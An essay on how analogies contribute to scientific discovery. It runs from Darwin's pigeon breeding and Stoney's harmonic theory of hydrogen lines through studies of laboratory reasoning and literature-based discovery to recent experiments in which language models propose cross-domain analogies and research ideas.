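Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with domestic animals, particularly pigeons. Breeders produce very different birds from one wild stock by choosing which ones mate in each generation. In Darwin's analogy, the struggle for existence corresponds to the breeder, and species correspond to breeds. The candidate inference is that nature can also accumulate small inherited differences, without anyone choosing.

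Darwin gave this inference only slight weight. In a May 1860 letter to the botanist John Henslow, he proposed to test whether natural selection explained a large number of other facts. Some scholars dispute this account of how he used the analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A well-informed judge in 1859 could have checked several parts of the analogy. Wild animals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and far more are born than survive. The main differences were also well known. Breeders have a purpose, and although they had changed pigeons enormously, the breeds could still interbreed. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, rejected the comparison in his 1858 essay. He argued that domestic animals live under human protection and that their peculiarities would disappear in the wild, so we can infer nothing from them about wild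 varieties.

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a more technical objection in 1867. Most naturalists thought that the characteristics of two parents blend in their offspring. If a rare animal is above average in some useful trait, and it and its descendants mate with average partners, the advantage halves with each generation. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of it remains. Breeders avoid this dilution by mating selected animals with each other, but nobody does this in nature.

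A judge who accepted blending and applied Bartha's test should have rated the analogy lower, because the target seemed to lack something essential to the breeders' success. The judge would have been wrong despite being careful, because parents pass on genes whole, so a useful variant does not fade by half in each generation. Biologists did not generally know this until they rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work in 1900. A serious objection to an analogy can come from a mistake in the background science, as this one did.

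The case also shows how hard it is to credit an analogy with a discovery. Darwin's inference was correct, and breeding gave him evidence for it and a persuasive way to present it. But Wallace reached the same theory while denying that the analogy was useful, so scientists would probably have had the theory of natural selection at about the same time without the analogy.

### Atoms as tuning forks

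A glowing gas gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which a prism separates into bright lines. It also absorbs light at those wavelengths, much as a tuning fork responds to its own note. This was a good reason to suppose that atoms vibrate like musical instruments. According to *Tuning the Atoms*, Anders Ångström's early treatment of the hydrogen lines relied on Leonhard Euler's theory of resonance, and the physicist George Johnstone Stoney compared hydrogen's fundamental vibration to that of a violin string.

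A string with a fundamental frequency f also sounds at 2f, 3f, 4f and so on. If atoms behave the same way, the frequencies of a gas's spectral lines should be whole-number multiples of one fundamental. In 1871 Stoney reported that three of the four visible lines of hydrogen fit this pattern extremely well, as the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a vibration with a wavelength of about 0.0131 millimetres.

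The explanation for this fit was wrong. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for all four lines, λ = hm²/(m² − 4), where λ is the wavelength, h is 364.56 nanometres and m is 3, 4, 5 or 6. Frequency is proportional to 1/λ, so it is also proportional to 1 − 4/m². The fit arose because three of the four values of 1 − 4/m² happen to be whole multiples of 1/36.

| Hydrogen line | m | 1 − 4/m² | In thirty-sixths | Stoney's harmonic |
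|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 656 nm | 3 | 5/9 | 20 | 20th |
| Blue-green, 486 nm | 4 | 3/4 | 27 | 27th |
| Violet, 434 nm | 5 | 21/25 | 30.24 | None |
| Violet, 410 nm | 6 | 8/9 | 32 | 32nd |

A judge in 1871 would have had good reason to encourage Stoney, because the analogy had a plausible mechanism and an accurate numerical result. Two warning signs were that the fourth visible line did not fit and that nothing explained why hydrogen should emit its 20th harmonic but not its 19th or 21st. With harmonics this high, a search among many lines will also find some close matches by chance. In 1881 the physicist Arthur Schuster compared the whole-number ratios in several spectra with what chance would produce, and found no convincing support for the simple harmonic law. He suspected an unknown law that reduces to harmonic ratios in special cases, as Balmer's formula does for hydrogen.

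So a judge could have lowered the estimate in 1881, and again in 1885. Overtones are evenly spaced and continue without limit, whereas Balmer's frequencies get closer together and approach a maximum as m increases. *On a New Law Connecting the Periods of Molecular Vibrations*, a letter from the 1890s, treats the search for harmonic ratios as a failure and Balmer's approach as the promising one. Quantum theory later explained that each line comes from an atom dropping between two energy levels, and a vibrating string does nothing equivalent.

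*Tuning the Atoms* reports that Balmer explained his formula in terms of overtones, from which he deduced a fundamental tone. If the musical analogy encouraged him to look for simple numbers, it contributed to a lasting discovery even though its main inference was false. That would count in favour of the research programme, but it would not have helped anyone predict spectral lines from the theory of vibrating strings.

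### Analogies in working laboratories

Letters, notebooks and papers preserve only part of a scientist's reasoning. To capture that reasoning as it happened, Dunbar, in *How scientists think*, spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, interviewing researchers and recording their weekly meetings. He then analysed 16 meetings, four from each laboratory, and had two people independently identify every analogy. A remark counted only if the speaker used knowledge of one thing to explain or modify an idea about another, rather than just saying the two were alike.

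The meetings contained 99 analogies, with between 2 and 14 in each meeting. Dunbar classified them by where the source came from and by the speaker's goal.

| Goal | Same organism | Other organism | Outside biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 | 23 |
| Design an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| Fix an experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Explain something | 23 | 20 | 2 | 45 |
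| Total | 40 | 57 | 2 | 99 |

Both analogies from outside biology served as explanations. In one, a researcher warned colleagues not to trust a result from a technique that copies DNA many times. The researcher said that if you do it a billion times, something will come out right by chance, just as a monkey will eventually type Shakespeare. The comparison makes the warning easier to understand but suggests no new hypothesis about DNA.

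When the biologists did form hypotheses by analogy, they usually turned to another organism. They often searched a database for genes with sequences similar to that of a new gene, then inferred that the new gene might do the same job as a known one. Such matches account for 31 of the 57 analogies with other organisms. Because the search compares structure directly, it avoids the failures of recall that psychologists find in their experiments. *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* (Dunbar and Blanchette, 2001) also reports that scientists at laboratory meetings frequently relied on structural similarities, unlike the participants in many memory experiments.

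Near analogies can be productive too. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing compounds that might relieve spasms when he noticed that one made the tails of mice curve into an S, as morphine does. He guessed that, like morphine, it might also relieve pain. It did, and the drug, pethidine, is still in use. The analogy was between two drugs, so it would not count as cross-domain.

Dunbar used his results to question two famous distant analogies. Ernest Rutherford supposedly worked out the structure of the atom by comparing it to the solar system, and the chemist August Kekulé supposedly discovered that benzene is a ring after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dunbar cites historical work arguing that neither analogy played any part in the discovery. Other evidence also casts doubt on both stories. In 1911 Rutherford argued that the atom contains a small, concentrated charge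 because experiments had shown a few particles bouncing back from thin metal foil. The comparison with planets also had a known flaw, because by the physics of the day an orbiting electron should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus. Kekulé proposed the ring in 1865 but did not tell the snake story publicly until 1890.

Saner and Schunn (1999), in *Analogies Out of the Blue*, examined at what stage of research psychologists use distant analogies, meaning those drawn from outside psychology. They recorded five research group meetings about work in progress and three formal talks about mostly finished work, all in one university department, and found 67 analogies. In both settings, about 80 percent of the analogies came from within psychology. Speakers used 71 percent of the distant analogies in the talks to make or support a point, but none of those in the meetings, where people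 only mentioned them in passing. The percentages imply about seven distant analogies in each setting, with five used to make or support a point in the talks. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time, but the numbers are very small, and the speakers and topics also differed.

Distant analogies could be rare and still important. One in a decade might be enough to matter to a laboratory, and Dunbar's sample is too small to rule that out. None of his 23 hypothesis-forming analogies came from outside biology, but if they were a random sample, the true share from outside biology could still be as high as about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Molecular biologists also have an unusually good way to find near sources, so researchers in other fields may depend more on distant ones. Saner and Schunn explicitly do not claim that scientists never use distant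 analogies.

Dunbar notes that Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard compiled a list of the most important scientific analogies of the past 2,000 years and found very few distant ones. This weakens the claim that distant analogies are important enough to make up for their rarity, though such a list can include only analogies that the historical record preserves. The evidence supports the conclusion that distant analogies are an uncommon source of hypotheses in everyday research, but it does not establish how valuable the exceptions are.

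### Unusual combinations in papers and designs

Researchers who want larger samples have to measure something simpler than analogy. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in each paper's reference list, it compared how often the pair occurred in the literature with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. A pair that occurs less often than chance would predict is atypical. Papers with mostly conventional pairs and a few very unusual ones were the most successful. About 9.1 percent of these papers were among the most cited 5 percent of all papers, nearly twice the average rate.

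This fits the idea that a borrowed element works best within familiar research, but it is not evidence about analogies themselves, because citations do not reliably track them. A biologist who cites a statistics journal may have just used a standard test, and an analogy drawn from everyday life leaves no citation. The effect is also a poor basis for choosing between projects, because about 91 percent of the papers with the favoured pattern were not hits.

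In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact ...*, Shi and Evans (2023) analysed tens of millions of research papers and patents with a model that predicts which keywords and which cited journals will appear together. The less probable a combination was under the model, the more likely the work was to be among the most cited 10 percent. The most surprising work typically came from scientists in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant one. This pattern is closer to cross-domain analogy, since these scientists may be carrying over a method from their own field. But a new combination of keywords does not show whether the researchers mapped one structure onto another, and the data exclude unusual work that was never published.

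Design research can examine sources more directly. In *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?*, Chan, Dow and Schunn (2015) studied hundreds of proposals on a website where people respond to design problems and name the ideas that inspired them. Across a dozen problems, proposals that cited sources did better than those that did not, and those with conceptually closer sources did better than those with more distant ones. This seems to contradict the studies of papers, but the measures differ. Success here meant making a shortlist, before anyone knew whether the proposal worked. Judges may undervalue ideas from distant sources, or such ideas may really be worse on average while producing a few exceptional successes. The average result is consistent with both explanations. The researchers also measured distance by comparing texts, so two descriptions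 with the same structure but different vocabulary could be scored as far apart.

### What the record leaves out

Researchers seldom publish failed analogies. A researcher who spends an afternoon on an idea from another field and finds a fatal difference has nothing to publish, and even when the failure takes a year, the only trace may be that the researcher changed topic. Stoney's harmonics are an exception because he published them and a successful formula replaced them.

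The remaining record can mislead readers about how often analogies succeed and why. Suppose scientists try 1,000 distant analogies and 10 prove productive. Historians write about all 10, along with 10 of the most instructive failures. Half of the analogies in the histories succeeded, although the true rate was 1 percent. If all 10 successes had a strong causal structure, readers might conclude that this structure made them productive, but 500 of the forgotten failures might have had one too.

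People also forget how they reached an idea, which distorts the record. Dunbar recorded one meeting at which a group used several analogies to work out that a disease they had attributed to one mechanism involved two separate ones. After one week, and again after one, three and nine months, he asked the researcher whose project it was how the discovery had happened. The researcher never mentioned the analogies from the meeting, which were all biological. Dunbar compares such analogies to scaffolding that scientists throw away once the new idea stands by itself. If they later add a more vivid comparison to explain the result, readers may take it for the origin of the idea. Published accounts would then understate the role of near analogies and overstate that of distant ones.

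Laboratory notebooks and drafts are better evidence than memoirs, so the dispute over Maxwell depends on letters and the order in which he wrote things down. But few scientists keep such complete records, and most of those whose papers survive in archives were successful.

No study has recorded a large set of cross-domain analogies when people first proposed them and then followed them all, so the base rate, the share of candidate analogies that turn out to be productive, is unknown. Dunbar counted how often scientists used analogies in meetings but did not track whether each one proved productive. The studies of papers measure success by citations, cover only work that was good enough to publish, and do not identify analogies. The rate would also depend on what counts as a candidate, since passing thoughts must fail far more often than ideas a scientist has examined for a month. It is probably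 low for untested distant analogies, given how rarely they appear in the reasoning of working groups, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether one in twenty succeeds or one in a thousand.

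## How language models find and propose analogies

Researchers were looking for systematic ways to connect distant fields long before language models existed. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson suggested from published articles alone that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the extremities. Language models can now propose a connection between almost any two fields in seconds and map the concepts of one onto the other, but there is little evidence about what share of these proposals work.

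### Swanson's hidden connections

Swanson observed that specialists seldom read each other's journals. If one group has shown that A is connected with B, and another that B is connected with C, the published work may imply a link between A and C that no one has noticed. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes how his method worked for Raynaud's syndrome.

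1. Swanson searched the literature on Raynaud's syndrome (A) for related findings. A few articles reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and that their red cells were less flexible than normal. These blood factors are B.
2. He then searched for articles on the same blood factors that did not mention Raynaud's syndrome in their titles. Some reported that fish oil (C) makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
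3. Since the two sets of articles did not refer to each other, he proposed the missing link himself, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

This is the open form of the method, which starts with one topic and looks for a partner. In the closed form, the researcher already suspects that A and C are related and looks for the B that connects them. Swanson used the same approach to link magnesium with migraine. Laboratory and clinical studies later confirmed his predictions, according to *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface*.

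The fish-oil link connects the syndrome to the oil through a third topic, the condition of the blood. It is not an analogy, because nothing in the syndrome corresponds to anything in the oil. But like a search for analogies, the method produces far more candidates than anyone can test. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, used a computer to record which genes, diseases, drugs and other items appeared together in 12.9 million medical abstracts and titles. This produced a network of 112,805 items with 10.9 million direct links.

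An average item in that network has about 193 direct links. In two steps it could reach 193 × 193, or about 37,000, other items, which is a third of the network. The actual share is larger because a few items link to nearly everything. The word "blood" appears in 17.5 percent of the records. Almost any disease therefore has an indirect link to almost any substance, and Wren concludes that the hard part is deciding which links are informative.

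To fix this, he discounted links that chance would produce anyway. If two items each appear in 10 percent of abstracts, they should appear together in about 1 percent by chance. If they appear together in 3 percent instead, the link scores 3. In the version that worked best, he treated an indirect link as no stronger than the weaker of its two halves. The method favours specific connections over ones that pass through a word like "blood", but it measures only how surprising a link is.

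*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* shows how much sifting remained even in Swanson's own case. Using only records from before 1986, a program found 1,852 terms that could link Raynaud's syndrome to something else. Depending on the ranking rule, between 4 and 8 percent of them were useful, and fish oil came 128th or 141st in the list of proposals. A trained filter and a restriction to relevant types of term cut the linking terms to 47 and raised fish oil to 45th at best. The people who built the filter already knew that fish oil was the answer they hoped to see near the top.

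### Whether models match structure or appearance

Swanson's method needs only words that occur together, but an analogy also needs a mapping. Psychologists began testing whether language models could produce one soon after the models became fluent. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu repeated Gick and Holyoak's experiment with a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, giving it the story of the general and then the tumour problem. *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies* (Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model found the solution and explained which parts of the story matched which parts of the problem. On a physics problem, it described the mapping correctly but could not turn it into a plausible solution.

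Both the general's story and the tumour problem had been in psychology textbooks for decades, so the model might have memorised the answer. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) therefore changed another of Webb's tests so that memorised answers would not help. In the original test, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the model has to change i j k l in the same way. The answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with other symbols. If the new alphabet begins q, d, m, x, b, and q d m changes to q d x, then d m x should change to d m b, because the last letter still moves one place along the new alphabet.

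*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that people did significantly better than every model in these tests, and that small changes to the alphabet made the models significantly worse. Some wrong answers followed a plausible but simpler rule, such as always putting the same character at the end. This suggests that those models relied partly on familiar sequences instead of the relation "next in order".

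Newer models do much better on a test with more realistic material. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used short stories that each illustrate a proverb. In one, someone recalls the hardships of starting a business and says that the most precious gold goes through the hottest furnace. The matching story is about a young presenter in a small village who becomes more resilient with each obstacle. A model received one story and scored 20 candidates from 0 to 10 for how closely each paralleled it. The candidates included wrong matches that resembled the story on the surface and right matches that did not.

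GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, scored a true match higher than a false one in 89 percent of comparisons. Two small Llama models did so in 49 and 45 percent, no better than guessing. The earlier failures therefore don't reflect what leading models can do now. But matching proverbs is easier than matching causes across two sciences, and the stories illustrate sayings that appear many times in every model's training data.

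Liu and colleagues asked people and models to design products inspired by unrelated things. One of the researchers scored all 1,400 results from 1, for copying only an appearance, to 5, for copying only a mechanism or principle. The models' ideas clustered near 5 and the people's near 1. Asked to design a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. For a backpack inspired by a cactus, people suggested thorns to deter thieves, and a model suggested spines that collect drinking water from the air.

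The participants may have put in less effort. But when the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy human, the answers became shorter and stayed mostly structural. When they told the models to answer like an artist who notices appearances, the answers mentioned the green paint again. So the models can give either kind of answer, and the instructions influence which. In all these tests, however, somebody else supplied the source or a short list of candidates, whereas a scientist with an unsolved problem also has to find the source.

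### Searching other fields with an explicit mapping

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, developed a way for language models to find and propose analogies. They built on earlier work, including Webb's and a 2025 paper by Sam Musker and colleagues, which had shown that language models have some latent ability for analogy. As in structure-mapping theory, an analogy in their system consists of pairs of objects and a set of shared relations.

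The method takes two steps, each a single request to a model. In the first, the model reads a biomedical problem, lists its main objects, what each one does and how they relate, and then proposes problems in other fields with similar relations. The model is instructed to pair objects by function, such as "delivers payload", and not by traits such as "is liquid". In the second step, the model receives the problem and one of these analogies, searches the other field for an existing method that works on the matching objects, and must name a specific publication that describes it.

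One analogy compares an implanted device that releases a cancer drug with an underground storage tank that leaks a chemical. The drug corresponds to the contaminant, and healthy tissue to the water supply that needs protection. In both, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through uneven material while other processes carry it away. The search step returned software that environmental engineers use to predict how contaminants travel through groundwater.

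The researchers compared the method with two simpler requests to find out whether the mapping itself helped. In one, they just asked the model for solutions. In the other, they asked it to name relevant fields and then look for solutions there, without an analogy. They used 50 problems from published biomedical papers that had borrowed an idea from another field, and had a model rewrite each problem to remove hints about that field. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each produced 50 solutions per problem with each method.

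They measured variety with the Vendi score, which uses the similarities between items in a set to calculate how many different items it effectively contains. A set of ten items scores 1 if they are all identical and 10 if they are completely dissimilar. To measure novelty, they had a model read up to ten related papers and decide whether anyone had already applied the method to that biomedical area.

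| Measure | Direct request | Other fields, no mapping | Explicit analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of fields per 150 solutions | 2.6 | 2.8 | About 5.7 |
| Effective number of solutions per 150 | 5.8 | 8.3 | About 16 |
| Share new to the area, Claude | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Share new to the area, GPT | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Share new to the area, Gemini | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

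Letting the models search other fields added surprisingly little variety. Without a mapping, they returned to the same few fields almost as often as when they answered directly. Listing the relations first seems to give each search a different starting point.

The novelty figures need more caution. When the researchers checked the scoring model against experts' ratings of 98 ideas about language processing, its labels of new or not new matched the experts' average about 63 percent of the time. That is slightly better than the 57 percent agreement among the experts themselves, but still imprecise. The score also doesn't distinguish between a method that is new to an area because nobody has thought of it and one that is new because it is obviously useless there.

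Four biomedical AI researchers then compared 50 pairs of solutions, with two judges per pair. In each pair, one solution was made with an explicit analogy and the other came from the other-fields request. The judges considered the analogy-based solution more novel in 78 percent of votes, but they called only 67 percent of the analogy-based solutions reasonable, compared with 86 percent of the others. The standard was lenient, since a solution failed only if it was nonsensical, irrelevant or clearly inapplicable. The judges agreed only slightly more than chance about which analogy-based solutions were reasonable.

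They had even more trouble judging the mappings. When people compared two analogies, they mostly agreed with the scoring model about which connected more distant fields. They agreed with it only 60 percent of the time about which had the deeper and more meaningful mapping, and they agreed with each other less often than chance would predict. These judges therefore could not reliably assess the quality that matters most in structure-mapping theory, at least from the quick scan that the instructions recommended.

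The scoring model also rated the fields in the new analogies as further apart than those in the 50 published papers. The published analogies had all led to a publishable method, so the system was pairing fields that were further apart than those where analogies had worked before. Such distant pairings may lead to undiscovered ideas, or the fields may be too far apart for the analogies to be useful.

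### Four biomedical trials

Shen and colleagues tried some of the solutions, which most research on machine-made ideas does not do. For each of four problems, a model generated analogies and a web-searching system found the methods. They used the search system because the other models had sometimes invented sources and software. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, then built one solution per problem.

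| Problem | Source | Borrowed method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how individual cells respond to a chemical | Consumers who respond differently to the same economic policy | Model the population as a mixture of subgroups | Error in the spread of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 when combined with an existing model |
| Find which signals between cells have an effect | A radio receiver picking a signal out of noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Best of 15 methods on one measure, competitive on another |
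| Measure how one half of the brain influences the other | Traffic between communication networks | A test for causes in data that change over time | Results similar to those of the existing method |
| Predict the properties of short genetic strands | The value of a chess piece on its square | Tables of values by position | Small, fairly consistent gains over a simple model |

The first result is the largest, but it depends on combining the borrowed method with the existing model. By itself, the borrowed method predicted the average change in each gene poorly, scoring 0.08 against the existing model's 0.47. The combination was nearly as accurate as the existing model and described the spread much better. The trial used one of the benchmark's six datasets. In the brain study, the new measure predicted the animals' later behaviour with a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.32 for the old one,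 and both margins of error included zero.

It is also unclear how much the analogies contributed. Statisticians in many fields model populations as mixtures of subgroups, and a biologist who asked one how to describe a varied population would probably hear about this method without any mention of consumers. The researchers had also already identified the weakness in their question, where they wrote that existing models learn only the average response and asked how to capture the full diversity. A good search engine might have been enough for a problem framed that precisely.

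Most importantly, the trials don't provide a success rate. The paper describes each solution as promising but gives no rule for choosing it from the many that the system can generate. A success with the first proposal is quite different from a success with the best-looking of fifty, and we can't tell from the results which is closer to what happened. Generating the ideas costs only about two cents per problem, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that not every analogy leads to a feasible solution and that checking feasibility remains a bottleneck.

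### The chess analogy in detail

The fourth trial concerned oligonucleotides, which are short strands of genetic material, some of them used as drugs. Researchers want to predict from a strand's sequence of units whether it will be effective or toxic. The effect of a group of units depends on its position in the strand. Large models flexible enough to learn this tend to overfit, which means that they memorise the few available examples, while other models ignore position altogether.

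A chess program has a similar need to value the same piece differently in different places. A knight in the centre of the board can reach eight squares and a knight in the corner only two, so the program looks up each piece's value in a table with an entry for every square. Many programs have two tables, because a good square early in the game can be a bad one later. A king should shelter near the edge in the opening and move towards the centre in the endgame. The program blends the two values:

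value = (1 − p) × opening value + p × endgame value

Here p rises from 0 to 1 as the game progresses. The method for oligonucleotides does the same with the centre and ends of the strand. In simplified form,

contribution of a unit = (1 − t) × central value + t × end value

where t is 0 at the centre and 1 at either end. If a unit is worth 4 in the centre and 1 at the ends, it contributes 2.5 halfway between. In this simplest form, the model has to learn only two numbers for each kind of unit, instead of one for every position, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

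| Source: chess | Target: oligonucleotides |
|---|---|
| Piece | Unit or short group of units |
| Square on the board | Position in the strand |
| Value of a piece on its square | Contribution of a unit at its position |
| Phase of the game | Distance from the centre of the strand |

The first three rows are a sound mapping, but the last row pairs position in the strand with the phase of the game when it is already paired with the square. Structure-mapping theory doesn't allow this. The relations also differ, since the phase of a game is the same for every piece on the board, while each unit in a strand has its own distance from the centre. A strict judge of structure would have marked the analogy down for the part that makes the method distinctive. The rest of the analogy was hardly new to biology, where position weight matrices have long been used to give each unit a score for each position.

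The researchers tested the method on the six smallest datasets in a benchmark, each with fewer than 1,000 measurements. They compared a simple linear model using the chess-style features with the benchmark's own linear model. They also tried a version that added k-mer counts (how often each short sequence occurs). The scores are correlations between predicted and measured values, so 1 would be perfect. Each table cell gives the results for the benchmark's two ways of dividing the data, randomly and by nucleobase.

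| Dataset | Linear model | Chess features | Chess features and k-mers | Best in benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLR7 | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.73 |
| TLR8 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| Cytotox LNA | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.72 |
| siRNAmod | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.53 |
| Ichihara | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.57 |
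| Shmushkovich | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.42 |

The chess features improved on the linear model in 11 of 12 comparisons, by about 0.04 on average. With k-mer counts added, the method beat the best model in the benchmark three times, by 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06, and tied once. Those margins are roughly the size of the variation in the scores. The comparison also has no model that uses k-mer counts alone, so the counts may account for some of the gain.

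By the definition used here, the chess analogy might count as productive in a small way, since it led to a working method. Biologists were already so close that they probably would have found the method just as soon without it. A forecaster asked in advance should have said that the analogy would improve predictions, and should probably have said that it would not change how people design these drugs.

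### Distance, originality and feasibility

The drop in "reasonable" ratings from 86 to 67 percent fits a pattern that Liu and colleagues measured on a much larger scale. They had 140 people and seven language models invent features for ten everyday products, such as a sofa, a car and a chef's knife. Under one set of instructions, each participant had to draw on a randomly assigned source, such as an octopus, a hospital or a tornado. Under the other, participants identified a user need and proposed a solution. The people contributed 1,400 ideas in total, and so did the models.

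A model rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same short style and removed any mention of the source, so that the comparison itself could not impress raters. About 1,000 other people then rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether they deserved investment. Each idea received about ten ratings.

Random sources raised people's average originality from 2.57 to 2.93. The models scored higher than people under both sets of instructions, but the sources did not raise the models' average. The researchers suggest, but could not test, that models may already draw on many fields when they answer an ordinary request.

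Both people and models produced more original ideas when the source was further from the product, a distance the researchers estimated by comparing the Wikipedia articles about the two. For the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, random sources made no difference across all pairs, but they raised originality by 0.12 points among the more distant half and by 0.24 among the most distant tenth. These gains are small on a five-point scale, and the ratings measured how unexpected an idea seemed, which a distant source almost guarantees.

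Originality and feasibility had a correlation of −0.74, so an idea one standard deviation above average in originality would tend to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation below average in feasibility. Originality had almost no correlation with usefulness (−0.08). Raters' willingness to invest correlated strongly with usefulness (0.71) but only weakly with originality (0.23).

Because of this trade-off, filtering ideas for feasibility will mostly discard original ones, while filtering for originality will keep many that cannot work. The trade-off is consistent with the design contests Chan, Dow and Schunn studied, where proposals with closer sources were shortlisted more often. But it was measured from the public's ratings of gadgets, and some of the correlation may reflect a general feeling that strange things are hard to build. Liu and colleagues point out that people judge feasibility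 by the methods they can currently imagine. Engineers and scientists would have better information than these raters did.

Copying mechanisms from the source made ideas more useful and more original, for both people and models. It also made them less feasible, perhaps because a backpack that collects water is harder to build than one with thorns. Structural depth is therefore a reason to expect more value from an idea if it works, but not to expect that it will work.

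In an older experiment, Ding and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 write 480 analogies for six design problems, and an expert guessed which would be useful. Other people then tried to use some of the analogies to rethink the problems. They rated the analogies a median of 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, and about 80 percent of the analogies led them to restate the problem in a new way. The expert's guesses did not correlate with the helpfulness ratings. This is weak evidence, because only one expert made guesses and the analogies that people tried came from the prompt that had produced mostly promising ones, so the guesses could not vary much. The experiment does show that an analogy can look useful, and even help people think, without anyone learning whether the resulting solution works.

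### How similar the proposals are

A model that can draw analogies from any field may still use only a few. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models for ten analogies to each of a set of short stories and metaphors. Even when the models were told to be creative and varied, each set of ten analogies covered only about two groups of subjects on average. Grok 4.5 was the most varied, with 3.5 groups. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers.

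The researchers tried several ways to increase variety, mostly by changing how a model picks its next word, and found that more variety usually meant lower quality. The drop in quality was sometimes small. For Mistral 7B, a simple change raised the diversity score from 0.33 to 0.53 while quality fell from 4.32 to 4.21 out of 5. Asking models to preserve the relations and change the subject also produced more variety than a plain request, consistent with the benefit Shen, Druckmann and Zou found from explicit mapping. Models may repeat themselves more on proverbs and metaphors than on research problems, because proverbs and metaphors have familiar stock comparisons.

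Evidence about research problems comes from studies of ideas in general, and most of those ideas are not analogies. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas from research agents, systems in which a model searches the literature and revises its own proposals. Each agent began with five related papers from one of 155 research areas. Measured by text similarity, the ideas within an area were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers from the same area. They were also closer to the five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

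The largest of the five models, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas and stayed closest to the starting papers, so the fairly small size of the other four probably doesn't explain the result. The design of the system made more difference. Agents that discussed proposals with one another, under instructions to produce something "unlike anything seen before", reached a distance of 0.38, while a single direct request reached 0.27. The comparison with human papers is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the human researchers had read much more than five articles and had years of their own work to draw on.

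Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied the kinds of ideas that models prefer. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired each one. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed an idea. Another model classified every idea by the gap it was meant to fill and the kind of method it used.

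| Type of idea | Human papers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate literatures or methods | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

When the researchers reduced ideas to one-sentence summaries, "integrate" was the main verb in 34 percent of the summaries of two models' ideas and 2 percent of the summaries of human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as the models to "replace" something, which usually meant changing one specific part of a known method. Extra reasoning raised the share of ideas that connected things from 50 to 71 percent in one model tested and from 52 to 59 percent in the other. Providing summaries of the full papers did not reduce this tendency.

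The task partly invites this behaviour, because asking a model to find gaps across several papers naturally leads it to propose joining them. The researchers tried other wordings and saw the same preference. The human ideas also came first, and the researchers chose the earlier papers to fit them, so people never faced the task that the models did. Still, the difference between models and people is large. A human researcher who suggests connecting two literatures has usually noticed something specific about them. Models suggest it about half the time whatever they read, so the suggestion alone is weak evidence that the two belong together. This is the same problem Swanson faced, except that models also supply fluent arguments for the links.

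Many of these proposals combine neighbouring methods without drawing any analogy between them. They may still be substantive, since the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human ones for identifying a precise obstacle.

Asking a second model is a poor way to get a different idea. Chen and colleagues found that when two models from different companies were given the same papers, their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 to the human idea. Tang and Yang also found that ideas from different models in the same area were more similar to each other than human papers were.

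A good analogy might provide an idea that nobody would have had, so differing from human research is not in itself a fault. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how well groups of agents matched the research that human communities went on to do, and found that they reached about 18 percent of the human level for ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest quality ratings, so a model can anticipate what people will study without proposing it well.

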